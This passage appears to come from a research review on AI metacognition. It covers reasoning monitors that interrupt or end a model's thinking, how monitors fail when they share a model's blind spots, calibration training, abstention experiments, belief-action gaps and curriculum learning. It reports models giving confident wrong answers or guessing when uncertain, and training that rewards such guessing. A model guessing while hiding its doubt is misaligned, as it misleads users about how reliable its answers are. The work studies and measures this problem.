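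The classifiers of Lugoloobi and colleagues, by contrast, did predict success to some extent. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared problems of different difficulty, whereas Goel and colleagues compared attempts that all contained a planted error. A controller that reads activations therefore needs a classifier trained for its particular decision. A classifier that detects an error in an earlier number can help the controller decide whether to recompute that number, but it doesn't estimate whether the final answer will be right.

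Goel and colleagues also tested three responses to an alarm:

- **Tell the model to recheck its work.** This broke correct solutions at roughly the rate that it rescued wrong ones.
- **Redo the previous stage.** The classifier raised far fewer alarms afterwards, on 32–39% of the corrupted problems instead of 96–100%, but accuracy didn't improve.
- **Write several continuations and keep the one with the least error-like activations.** This rescued more solutions than it broke on all three models tested. On Llama-3.1-8B it rescued four and broke none, at around ten times the usual computation.

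The second result suggests that the planted error often wasn't what made the answer wrong. Without extended reasoning, the models solved only 23–31% of the clean problems, and corruption lowered that by 4 to 8 points. This left few failures caused by the planted error to predict or repair, so the near-chance figures should be checked on stronger models. The errors were also planted in the text, where a reader could have found them by redoing the arithmetic, so the classifier's success doesn't show that a model's activations would reveal a mistake the model had made itself.

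### Monitors that read the reasoning

A separate monitor can also work from the text alone. *SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is based on the observation that reasoning models often write down signs of a problem but don't act on them. A model may state that a question lacks a necessary number and still work out a definite answer.

SOMA pairs the reasoning model with Jev, a fast commercial model that reads a text and estimates the probability that a given statement about it is true. About every 256 tokens, SOMA pauses the reasoning so that Jev can score one statement. For unanswerable questions, the statement is that the reasoning model has found missing or contradictory information but is still working toward an answer. For overthinking, it is that the model has reached an answer and keeps rechecking it without a specific reason.

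A running score S combines these judgments. After each one, with p as Jev's probability, the system updates it:

S = the larger of 0 and S + log(p / (1 − p))

Probabilities above 50% raise the score, S, and lower ones reduce it, so one odd reading has little effect. The first time S rises above zero, SOMA inserts a reminder into the reasoning and resets S. If S then climbs to a threshold, SOMA ends the reasoning and has the model write a final answer or a refusal.

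One question asked for the value of a fraction but left out the last term of a sum in the denominator. On its own, Qwen3-8B detected the missing term, assumed a value for it, and answered after 6,148 tokens. With SOMA, the model received a reminder at the first pause. The next three probabilities were 0.85, 0.88 and 0.94, raising the score to 1.73, 3.73 and 6.48. The last score exceeded the threshold of 4, so SOMA took over, and the model declined to answer after 1,392 tokens.

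*MetaCtrl* instead trains its monitor. When the reasoning model finishes a paragraph, the controller reads the problem and the reasoning so far and picks one of four actions. It learned to choose by reinforcement learning, receiving −1 for a wrong final answer and 1 for a right one, plus a bonus of up to 0.5 if the attempt was shorter than the other correct attempts at the same problem. If two attempts reached the right answer in 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, the controller would receive 1.5 for the shorter and 1 for the longer. Wrong answers got no bonus for brevity, so the controller had no reason to cut reasoning short if that made the answer wrong.

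| | SOMA | *MetaCtrl* |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Jev, with no extra training | A model with 4 billion parameters, trained for the job |
| What it reads | The problem and the latest part of the reasoning | The problem and the reasoning as it develops |
| Actions | Remind the model, then end its reasoning | Let it continue, ask it to be brief, send it straight to the answer, or have it conclude |
| Gains | 36% and 16% fewer tokens on two models, with slightly higher accuracy; refusals of unanswerable questions up from 70.5% to 87.2% and from 38.2% to 59.4% | 53.3% fewer tokens and 4.7 points more accuracy on the model used in training; 50.3% fewer and 2.9 points more on Qwen3-14B |
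| Costs | Payment for each call to Jev; wrongful refusals up from 2.4% to 8.0% and from 2.1% to 4.8% | A training run, plus memory for a second model |

The token counts for SOMA leave out Jev's processing, and Qian and colleagues didn't measure the total time. With the trained controller, the average time per problem fell by 49.5% to 73.3%, even when both models shared one graphics processor.

These gains are good evidence that a separate monitor can detect wasted effort, but weaker evidence that it can detect errors. SOMA is designed not to judge whether an answer is right. In one case, a model made an arithmetic slip, reached 81/625 and began to recheck it. Jev correctly classified the recheck as not prompted by a specific concern, and SOMA ended the reasoning. Without this intervention, the same attempt would have found the slip and reached the right answer, 243/625. In another case,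 SOMA made a model refuse a polynomial problem that it could solve, apparently because the wording looked incomplete.

*MetaCtrl* does train on correctness, but its controller can only regulate how much the model reasons. Adding an action for requesting a check lowered accuracy and shrank the savings on all five tests. *MetaCtrl*'s accuracy gains probably come partly from stopping a model before further reasoning leads it away from a good solution.

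A model with greater general ability isn't necessarily a better monitor, either. The study also tested five much more general models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, as controllers for the same decisions, without special training. On one standard mathematics test, the reasoning model solved 85.2% of the problems by itself, 88.0% with the small trained controller, and less than 85.2% with any of the five general models in control. Several of the general models cut the reasoning short too often on hard problems.

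### Does the monitor share the reasoner's blind spots?

A monitor catches errors that the reasoner misses only if the two fail on different things. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and a monitor catches 80% of them. If a second monitor is equally accurate and its misses are unrelated to the first one's, the two together leave 4 errors. But if 40 of the errors come from false beliefs that the agent and both monitors share, neither monitor may catch any of those 40. If each still catches 80% of the other 60, one monitor leaves 52 errors and two leave about 42. Adding more monitors with the same false beliefs could not reduce the total below 40.

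Language models learn from much of the same text, so such overlap is likely. The controller in *MetaCtrl* began as a Qwen model, and most of the models it steered were also built on Qwen. With a model built on Llama, accuracy also held steady or improved on all six tests. This shows that the controller's decisions transfer between model families, but it doesn't need the right answer to detect that a model is repeating itself. A direct test would collect questions that a model consistently gets wrong and compare how many of the errors a fresh copy of the model, another model from the same family and a model from another company each catch.

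How separate the monitor must be depends on the error. If a model misses a slip because it is committed to what it just wrote, a second pass by the same model may be enough. If it lacks the skill to judge a step, a stronger model may help. If the error is a false belief common in the training text, the monitor needs outside evidence, such as a reference work, a program's calculation or an experiment. The judge in Theron's study was given the correct solution to each problem, which a monitor in practical use usually won't have.

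The choice between self-monitoring and a separate monitor therefore involves two questions, what evidence the monitor uses and what interprets that evidence. A classifier on a model's activations is a separate program that uses evidence from inside the model, while a model rereading its own proof is checking itself with evidence an outside reader could also see. An agent could use both methods, along with outside checks for its most important answers.

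### Training a model to report better confidence

Another response is to improve the system's own signal. Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out, this encourages a model to guess when it is uncertain, because a wrong guess scores no worse than admitting ignorance. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that such training often makes calibration worse, and proposes a different reward:

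reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 100% confidence yields 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40 on average, while stating 70% yields 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49, the highest possible average for that answer.

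A model gains nothing by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting zero confidence, because this avoids any penalty but earns 0. If p is the chance that an answer is right and the model reports it honestly, the average reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing its most likely answer and stating its true chance of being right.

According to *Beyond Binary Rewards*, models trained this way became much better calibrated and stayed accurate, both on the kinds of task used in training and on others. They outperformed models with ordinary training and classifiers trained to score the answers afterwards. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier score to the tokens that express confidence, and proves that a model minimises the penalty by putting all its probability on the available confidence figure closest to its real chance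 of being right. Such proofs describe the best possible result of the training, which a real model may not reach.

One obstacle is that reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that the range of confidence a model expresses before this training therefore limits what it can learn. If a model states confidence below 50% once in 1,000 attempts, and training uses eight attempts per problem, fewer than 1% of problems will produce a low figure to reward. The models in Theron's study, which almost always gave 95% or more, would be poor starting points. The paper proposes training the model on examples that cover a wide range of well-calibrated confidence before using reinforcement learning.

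*RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as its confidence in the answer. This is closer to what an agent needs to stop at a bad step, though accurate confidence in the final answer wouldn't by itself show that the model can locate its mistakes.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) changes the model's answers instead of its stated confidence. The model attempts each problem several times. A right answer earns more reward if it agrees with the other attempts, and a wrong answer earns more if it disagrees with them. This is meant to make right answers cluster and wrong ones scatter, so that agreement becomes a better guide to accuracy. The paper reports gains in both calibration and discrimination. The method deals with consistent errors more directly than the others do, but it can scatter wrong answers only on training problems with known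 solutions, so a false belief about something else may survive.

The reports of better calibration on new tasks may be compatible with the finding by Yax and colleagues that their models' confidence stopped tracking accuracy on distant topics. A model that learns to base its confidence on consistency will usually become better calibrated on all topics, because consistent answers are right more often than scattered ones, but it will still be confident in its consistent errors. Written reasoning could also give a model grounds for doubt that were unavailable to Yax and colleagues' models, which answered directly. To test whether a model can doubt its consistent errors, researchers would have to take answers it gives almost every time on an unfamiliar subject and measure whether its trained confidence is lower for the wrong ones. The average calibration score over a set of new questions can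 improve a great deal without any change in that difference.

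## Do systems act on what they monitor?

A system can have accurate confidence and still make bad decisions. Suppose the agent with thirty problems gives its answer to problem 12 a 40% chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses three points, it should leave that problem blank. But the process that chooses between answering and leaving a blank may never receive the 40% figure, or may receive it only after the agent has handed in the answer. The figure may also come in a form the process can't use, such as an activation pattern that no later step reads, or a number with no rule for what to do at 40%.

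Experiments on whether language models act on what they monitor seem to conflict. In some, a model's confidence largely determines whether it answers. In others, models estimate their chances of success fairly well but don't act on those estimates.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

The best evidence for a connection comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, in which Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. The models had to reply with a single digit and no reasoning.

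In the first phase, the models had to pick one of the four answers. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its choice, then used other questions to rescale these probabilities to match the model's real accuracy. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.90.

The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although they all had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its confidence from the first phase best predicted which ones, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording or how much relevant text Wikipedia had. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, though nobody had given it a threshold. The shift from abstaining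 to answering was gradual, and ten more points of confidence made it about 12 points less likely to abstain.

So GPT-4o used its confidence, but not very well. It got 69.1% of the questions it answered right, only slightly more than when it had to answer everything. If it had left blank the 56.6% of questions on which it was least confident, an AUROC of 0.90 implies that it would have got more than 90% of the rest right (assuming that confidence follows a bell curve for both right and wrong answers). With one point for a right answer and minus three for a wrong one, its score on 1,000 questions would have been −452 in the first phase, when it had to answer, and −102 in the second, when it could abstain. Leaving every question blank would have scored zero.

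### Raising and lowering confidence

Confidence could correlate with abstention without affecting it, so in the third phase Kumaran and colleagues changed the model's confidence directly. They used Gemma 3 27B because they needed access to a model's activations. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly favored its answer over abstaining and 25 on which it favored its answer only weakly. They then subtracted the average activations for the weak group from the average for the strong group. Adding this difference to Gemma's activations should raise its confidence, and subtracting the difference should lower it.

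On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time when the researchers did not alter its confidence, 66.5% when they lowered it as far as they could, and 7.0% when they raised it as far as they could. As it answered more questions, its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each of several routes. Moving confidence from abstaining to the real answers accounted for 67.1% of the effect, and changing how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence accounted for 26.2%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the intervention worked mainly by changing confidence rather than the decision rule.

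This division is less convincing than the change in abstention itself. The measure of the first route includes the probability that Gemma gives to the abstention option. Gemma always chooses the most probable option, so a large enough shift in that measure is itself a decision to answer. Similarly, the activation pattern may partly represent willingness to answer, because it came from questions that differed in how much Gemma preferred answering to abstaining. Kumaran and colleagues took the pattern from the second phase because researchers normally derive such patterns from the setting in which they apply them. A pattern from the first phase, where abstaining was impossible, would be a cleaner test of confidence.

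### Giving the model a threshold

In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold T, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o's confidence and the threshold had about equally strong effects on whether it abstained. From its choices, the researchers estimated the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain:

T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

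If a model followed the instruction exactly, T would equal its confidence. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, T was about 46%, so it often abstained when the instruction told it to answer. DeepSeek's model gave almost equal weight to its confidence and the threshold, while Gemma gave more weight to the threshold.

With the original wording, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. The wording of an instruction can therefore affect whether a confidence signal controls a decision.

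Kumaran and colleagues also showed each model its answers from the first phase and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-level scale. The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the answer probabilities did, and the two measures correlated modestly, at about 0.3 to 0.4. Yet in all four models, the ratings helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities and question difficulty. The decision to abstain apparently draws on a self-assessment that the answer probabilities don't fully contain.

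Classifiers could partly predict both measures from Gemma's activations just before it answered. The same activations predicted poorly whether the answer was right (an AUROC of 0.59), and they contained no further information about correctness that helped to predict abstention. So Gemma tended to abstain when it was unsure, which was not always when it was wrong. This fits the evidence that models' confidence often tracks the consistency of their answers.

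### Reasoning effort that doesn't follow confidence

A model that works on a problem for thousands of tokens must make many more decisions, without being given a list of options. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, by Cao and colleagues, tested whether models adjust their effort to their own estimates of success. Nine models gave a feeling-of-knowing score before solving each problem, without doing any calculation. After answering, they gave a second score, which Cao and colleagues call a judgment of learning, although it measures confidence in the answer just given, not expected later recall.

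The models got more problems right when either score was high, but the length of their reasoning didn't vary consistently with the scores. Some models wrote more when they were confident, while others wrote less. A model may be right to stop early on a problem it can't solve, so writing less when in doubt isn't necessarily a mistake. To find out whether more effort would have helped, the researchers had to apply it to the doubtful problems and check whether the models did better.

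They did so with an external controller, which they tested on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It works as follows:

1. Before the test, the model tries 100 practice problems with known answers. A simple classifier learns how its two scores relate to its chance of being right.
2. On a new problem, the model gives its feeling-of-knowing score, solves the problem, and gives its confidence in the answer along with a reason for it.
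3. The classifier combines the two scores. If it trusts the attempt, the controller accepts the answer.
4. Otherwise the model tries again, up to a maximum of four attempts. It sees its earlier answers, its confidence in them and its reasons, but not its earlier working.
5. If there are several attempts, the model compares their working and answers and picks one. At this stage, the controller hides all the confidence scores.

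The controller raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9% on 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning. The gain was largest on hard programming problems, where accuracy rose from 55.0% to 74.6%. Accuracy fell slightly on easy ones.

| Method | Average attempts | Cost per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1.0 | $0.29 | 48.3% |
| Criticise and revise the answer | 1.5 | $0.45 | 52.4% |
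| Force longer reasoning | 1.0 | $0.67 | 51.5% |
| Four attempts, scored by another model | 4.0 | $1.32 | 49.8% |
| Four attempts, compared by a model | 4.0 | $1.42 | 53.7% |
| Controller | 2.4 | $0.78 | 56.9% |

The controller was more accurate than both methods that always made four attempts, and it cost little more than half as much. Revising the answer may still suit a tight budget, because it gave nearly half the gain for a third of the extra cost.

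In its last step, the controller hides confidence scores because they vary much more between problems than between attempts at the same problem. The standard deviation was 0.270 between problems but typically 0.048 between attempts at the same problem. If a model is 35% confident in one attempt and 38% in another, both scores suggest that the problem needs more work, but the difference between them is little help in choosing the better answer. In a smaller test on 100 problems, picking the most confident of four attempts gave 44% accuracy, no better than a single attempt.

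Hiding the earlier working from new attempts may also help. In the smaller test, accuracy was 47% with the normal controller, which hides it, and 40% when the model could see it, perhaps because the model repeated its earlier mistakes. But the margins of error were around ten points either way, so these comparisons are only suggestive. Retrying at random, with the same average number of attempts, gave 45.7%, so it is uncertain how much of the overall gain came from using confidence and how much from making more attempts and comparing them well.

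The gains suggest that the low-confidence problems were worth more work. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on problems where Sonnet had low confidence in its first answer, but fell from 67% to 64% where it had high confidence. A controller that relies on the model's confidence can't do much about confident mistakes, which made up about a third of the high-confidence answers.

Of the nine models, only Sonnet 4.6 had scores that passed all the discrimination and calibration tests. Gemini 3 Flash's scores ranked its answers well but were badly calibrated, a problem the classifier could largely correct. Gemma 4's feeling-of-knowing scores were barely better than chance.

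### Informing the model or taking the decision away

If models fail to use what they know about themselves, the simplest remedy would be to give them that information. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested this on 16 models. (This is not the Wang who compared people and models on visual puzzles.) Each model first answered questions in eight areas, such as arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social understanding. An area counted as weak if the model's accuracy there was below its own median. The model then received two-part tasks, with each part needing skills from a different area. It could do each part itself, use a tool or pass the part on.

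The main measure was the confident failure rate, the share of parts in weak areas that a model did by itself and got wrong. Wang compared four conditions:

| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| The model receives only the task | 0.600 |
| It also receives its own scores from the first test | 0.605 |
| It receives the scores and an instruction to act on them | 0.514 |
| An external rule uses the scores to decide what the model may do | 0.143 |

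Giving the models their scores made no detectable difference. Adding an instruction helped somewhat, and taking the decision away from the models helped far more. Wang concludes that the problem lies in control rather than monitoring, and that external rules are a better way to make agents safe than improving their self-knowledge.

The last result follows partly from how it was measured. If the rule stops a model from attempting parts in its weak areas, the model can't fail at them by itself, whatever happens to the parts it passes on. A better measure would be whether the whole system gets more work right. With the rule, models passed on 54.3% of all parts, up from 10.2%, and they would not have failed 38.7% of the parts they passed on. The share of kept parts that they got right rose only from about 36% to 46%.

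The benefit therefore depends on how often the helper gets the remaining parts right. If the helper is always right, the share of parts completed correctly rises from 42.6% to 75.3%. In a separate trial, the people and tools that received such parts were right only 50.2% of the time. At that rate, the rule raises the system's success from about 37% to 47%, which is worthwhile if help takes little time or money.

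There are other reasons for caution. Wang worked alone and tested mostly older open models, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only leading proprietary model. In one check of the data, technical failures had removed 28% of the records for the two-part tasks. Counting the missing records as wrong answers lowered the reduction in confident failures from about 73% to 56%.

The evidence that the models knew their weaknesses is also weaker than the evidence that they failed to act. One of the main measures of self-knowledge is how much a model's accuracy differs between betting on its answers and answering freely. This difference can come from the format of the question, so it doesn't show that the model knows where it is weak. Some models may therefore have lacked this self-knowledge, although that wouldn't explain why giving them the scores had no effect.

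### The gap between belief and action

An agent can also fail to act on what it knows about the task. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, October 2026) put the model gpt-oss-20b in a simple maze where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At every step, the model saw the full map, reasoned in writing and chose one of four directions.

The researchers estimated the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door with classifiers that read its activations. They inferred how much it valued each situation from the moves it chose. They then calculated how much value it lost by not choosing the best move according to its own beliefs:

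gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move chosen

Suppose the model assigns an 80% probability to being in a square where moving left is worth 1 and moving up is worth 0, and a 20% probability to being in a square where these values are reversed. Moving left is then worth 0.8 on average, and moving up is worth 0.2. If the model moves up, the gap between the best action's value and the chosen action's value is 0.6. A model with mistaken beliefs can still have a gap of zero, because the gap measures only whether the action fits the beliefs.

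Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to choose immediately and 0.268 after it reasoned. Yet the classifiers read the model's location less accurately after reasoning, getting 13.1% exactly right instead of 34.8%. Reasoning seems to have helped the model turn its information into a move, without making that information more precise.

The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the researchers estimated the model's values separately before and after reasoning. The values estimated before reasoning predicted only 29.2% of the moves in new situations, compared with 25% for guessing. Those estimated after reasoning predicted 45.2%. Part of the apparent gap before reasoning may therefore come from a poor estimate of the model's values.

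Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a move. Its preferred move changed six times on average and typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. Only 14 of the 682 changes coincided with a change in whether one of the model's reports about the maze was correct. In 66 of 161 switches from a good move to a bad one, all six of its reports were right throughout. In three other cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way but still moved into it.

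The halfway point matters for a monitor because a warning near the end of the reasoning may come too late for the model to consider. Late warnings can still work if they are blunt enough. When the researchers added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to it if it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%. It switched 62.5% of the time even when that probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed its preference in only 9.6% of cases.

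Changing the activations had much less effect. A pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random pattern. Yet a classifier could predict how decided the model was from activations in the same place. So information can be easy for a researcher to read but ineffective for controlling the model, at least with the methods tried here.

### How often leading models guess

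Most of these experiments used models that are no longer the best available. More recent figures come from the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose researchers Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A right answer adds to the score, a wrong one reduces it by the same amount, and declining to answer has no effect. The company also reports what it calls a hallucination rate:

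hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model answered wrongly, partially or not at all. It roughly measures how often the model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one when the test appeared. The best models now do much better, but they differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current version of the test, lists the lowest guessing rate as 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September, and in November the company measured 59% for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

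The model that guesses least often on questions it can't answer isn't necessarily the most reliable. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest overall score, 67, with 79% of its answers right. These figures imply that about 12% of its answers are wrong, so it guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer. It leads because there are few such questions. By contrast, the very small model LFM3-1.7B guesses on only 8% of the questions it can't answer, and a model could get a rate of 0% by declining every question.

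Which behaviour is better depends on the penalty for errors. Compare Fable 5.2 with an imaginary model that gets 60% of questions right and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest, or 1.6% of all questions. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, Fable scores 67 per hundred questions and the imaginary model about 58. If a wrong answer loses three points, Fable scores 43 and the imaginary model about 55. An agent facing the larger penalty would have reason to change how often it guesses, even if it learned no new facts.

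The rates don't show why a model guesses. It may have no sign that its answer is wrong, or it may have one and answer anyway. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to measure the model's confidence on the same questions.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Task length may explain part of the difference, but not all of it. Models may be able to use confidence for a single quick choice but lose track of it over a long task. Kumaran and colleagues asked for one digit, and they acknowledge that their result may not extend to models that reason at length, where doubt can come from any step. The problems in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* could take long reasoning and several attempts. But the two-part tasks in *MIRROR* were also short, and models mostly attempted them even though they could pass on either part.

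How the choice is presented probably matters more. Kumaran and colleagues listed abstention beside the answers and warned the models to be careful. In Wang's experiment, the scores had no effect until the models were told to use them. Most of Theron's models made better use of a low confidence figure when the prompt included instructions for responding to it. A model in the middle of a long derivation usually gets neither a list of options that includes abstaining nor instructions like these. An agent's designer could supply both at fixed points, which would take far fewer tokens than a second attempt.

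The experiments also concern different kinds of self-knowledge. A model's confidence in each answer can distinguish between two questions on the same topic, but its average score in that area can't. A model told that it gets 40% of spatial problems right has some reason to pass on the next one, but its confidence that this particular problem is easy may outweigh that reason. That confidence may be misplaced, as it often is in people. If so, the models in *MIRROR* were acting on their confidence, but it was inaccurate.

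Training could explain the differences between models. Rewarding only right answers encourages guessing, so a model may learn to answer even when it has detected its own doubt. The four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed abstained on 27% to 82% of questions in the second phase, and the researchers dropped Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4%. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92% for the model before it, with only a modest rise in accuracy. This suggests that its developer changed when the model answers, though the figures don't show how. Wang also cites work by Schmied and colleagues in which reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between what models knew and what they did.

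Whether a system acts on a signal could also depend on where the signal occurs. Gemma's activations contained almost no information about its confidence at the end of the question, before it had read the possible answers. The information was present just before it answered, when it chose between answering and abstaining. In a longer task, doubt may arise many steps before the decision it should affect. A confidence score given in response to a separate question may never enter the text the model reasons from, and an activation that a classifier can read may not influence the next step.

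Writing the information into the text seems to be the most dependable way to make it influence the decision. This worked in the maze and in Theron's experiment, and Cao and colleagues' controller also does it by showing the model its earlier doubts. But false text can influence a model too. A false statement about the best move changed the maze agent's decision, and a false alarm made Theron's models abandon sound work.

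No experiment has yet compared these explanations directly. Researchers could give one model a set of long problems and record its confidence at regular points, from both its activations and its reports. At some points they would explicitly offer the model a choice to continue, start again or pass the problem on, and at others they would leave it alone. They could then train copies of the model with different penalties for wrong answers. If confidence predicted the model's choices only when they were explicitly offered, its failure to act on confidence would come from how the task presents decisions. If confidence predicted choices only in copies trained with a penalty, the failure would come from the reward.

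## What must a learner know about its own learning?

So far the agent's abilities have stayed the same while it worked on problems. Now it has a free week before the next exam, and must decide which kinds of problem to practise, by what method, and when to stop. Training changes the system that the agent is monitoring, so a success rate that was accurate on Monday may be wrong by Thursday.

A learner can choose what to practise in two main ways. It can look for gaps in its knowledge and repair them, as Meta-AQUA did with its learning goals. Or it can track learning progress, the rate at which its success on each task is changing, and practise where that rate is highest. An agent that diagnoses its mistakes in geometry may find out what is wrong without knowing whether a week is long enough to fix it. If it tracks only learning progress, it can see that geometry practice is improving its results,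 but not why.

### Measuring learning progress

Ideally, a learner would know how much it would improve at a task by practising it next. It can't observe that, so most methods use recent improvement as a stand-in:

learning progress = success rate over the latest n attempts − success rate over the n attempts before them

Suppose the agent has tried three kinds of problem 40 times each, so that n is 20:

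| Problem | Solved in the first 20 | Solved in the latest 20 | Current error rate | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear equations (mastered) | 19 | 19 | 5% | 0 |
| Puzzles with no solution (impossible) | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Geometry (improving) | 6 | 11 | 45% | +25 points |

An agent that chose what to practise by its learning progress would pick geometry. One that practised whatever it got wrong most often would spend the week on the impossible puzzles. One that looked for novelty could end up there too, since somebody can always write another unfamiliar puzzle with no solution.

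A learner that practises tasks of medium difficulty would also pick geometry, and language models are often trained with this rule. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) describes a method that favours problems whose estimated success rate is closest to 50%, and *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes methods that drop problems a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. The rule fails on a task such as predicting coin tosses, where the success rate stays at 50% however much the learner practises.

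Noise is the main weakness of learning progress as a measure. If the true success rate stays at 50%, the difference between two batches of 20 attempts has a standard deviation of about 16 points, so the 25-point gain in geometry could still be luck. Many methods use the absolute value of the difference so that the learner also practices skills that are getting worse. With absolute values, chance rises and falls no longer cancel out, and the coin-toss task shows about 13 points of apparent progress on average.

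With batches of 100, the standard deviation falls to 7 points, but the estimate can still show progress for up to 200 attempts after learning has stopped, compared with up to 40 for batches of 20.

To decide when to stop, the learner also needs a target. Oh and Gobet formalise Nelson and Narens's suggestion that students aim above the level they need, to allow for forgetting. With a target of 80% and a 10% allowance, the agent would practise until it reached 88%.

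### Predicting progress across thousands of goals

Keeping a separate record for each task works for three tasks but not for 25,000. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a language-model agent in Little-Zoo, a text game where it picks up objects and grows plants and animals. About 80% of the game's 25,000 goals were impossible, often for reasons that are hard to spot. For instance, the agent can't grow a lion if there is no water for the plants at the bottom of the food chain. Only 0.1% of the goals involved growing carnivores. In 500,000 episodes, an agent that chose goals at random would try each one about 20 times, which is too few to measure progress on each goal separately.

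MAGELLAN therefore predicts success from the wording of the goal, in four steps:

1. A second copy of the agent's language model reads the goal, and a small network turns its internal state into a probability of success.
2. The system trains this predictor on the agent's recent goals and results. Similar goals have similar internal states, so a result on one goal also changes the predictions for others like it.
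3. The system keeps earlier versions of the predictor. Learning progress on a goal is the absolute difference between the current prediction and an older one.
4. The agent picks goals in proportion to this progress, apart from a share of random choices that falls from 100% to 20%.

Like the models that Yax and colleagues trained to predict their own accuracy, the predictor learns from a record of results.

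Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with choosing goals at random, keeping a separate record for each goal, and keeping records for groups of goals that experts had defined. They ruled out retesting the agent on every goal at intervals because it took too much computation. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach 90% success in every category. On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's predictions of success were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the expert groups and 0.53 for the separate records, which assumed zero success on any new goal.

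The agent with expert groups still learned faster. The researchers had put all the impossible goals in one group, so this agent could discard them together, while MAGELLAN had to encounter them one at a time. Few designers would have a list of impossible goals. The agent's model was also very small, with 248 million parameters, and Gaven and colleagues warn against applying the results to open-ended learning in the real world.

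### When practising one task helps another

Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, work out when a learner should simply practise the task on which it expects to improve most. They show that this is the best choice under three conditions:

- All tasks matter equally.
- Practising one task doesn't immediately change performance on the others.
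- Practising one task doesn't change how much the learner can gain from later practice.

The last two often fail. Algebra practice may add little to an algebra score but make calculus learnable. A learner also can't use past progress to rank tasks on which it has never succeeded, although some may be almost within reach and others hopeless.

Pappalardo and colleagues addressed both problems by asking a language model, before training, which goals would help with which others and which successes would suggest that the learner was ready to practise a goal. They combined its answers with measured learning progress on 256 goals in Craftax, a game of exploration and crafting.

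When only one goal counted, the combined method reached average success rates of 44% on entering the dungeon, 17% on collecting 64 pieces of wood and 79% on placing a furnace. Learning progress alone reached 2%, 0% and 0%. Practising only the target also ended at 0%. The comparison puts learning progress at a disadvantage, because that version valued only the target and so chose among the other goals at random until the target began to improve. Still, the comparison shows that a learner with a distant goal needs to know how skills build on one another.

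When all 256 goals counted equally, choosing goals by learning progress worked better than choosing them at random or choosing those of medium difficulty. With the same weighting, the language model's advice mostly sped up early learning. It made a lasting difference only for a learner that could reuse whole behaviours from other goals. That learner succeeded 31.3% of the time with the advice and 25.5% without it.

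### Learning which method works where

A learner must also choose a method. Suppose it can solve a problem by drawing a diagram or by writing equations. Diagrams work on 80% of geometry problems and 30% of algebra problems, while equations work on 40% of geometry problems and 70% of algebra problems. If an exam is half geometry and half algebra, each method averages 55%, so the averages give no reason to prefer either. A learner that used the better method for each type of problem would average 75%.

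Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, propose that people learn to choose in this way. In their model, a person predicts two things about each strategy from visible features of the problem, and combines them:

value of a strategy = expected reward − (value of time × expected time)

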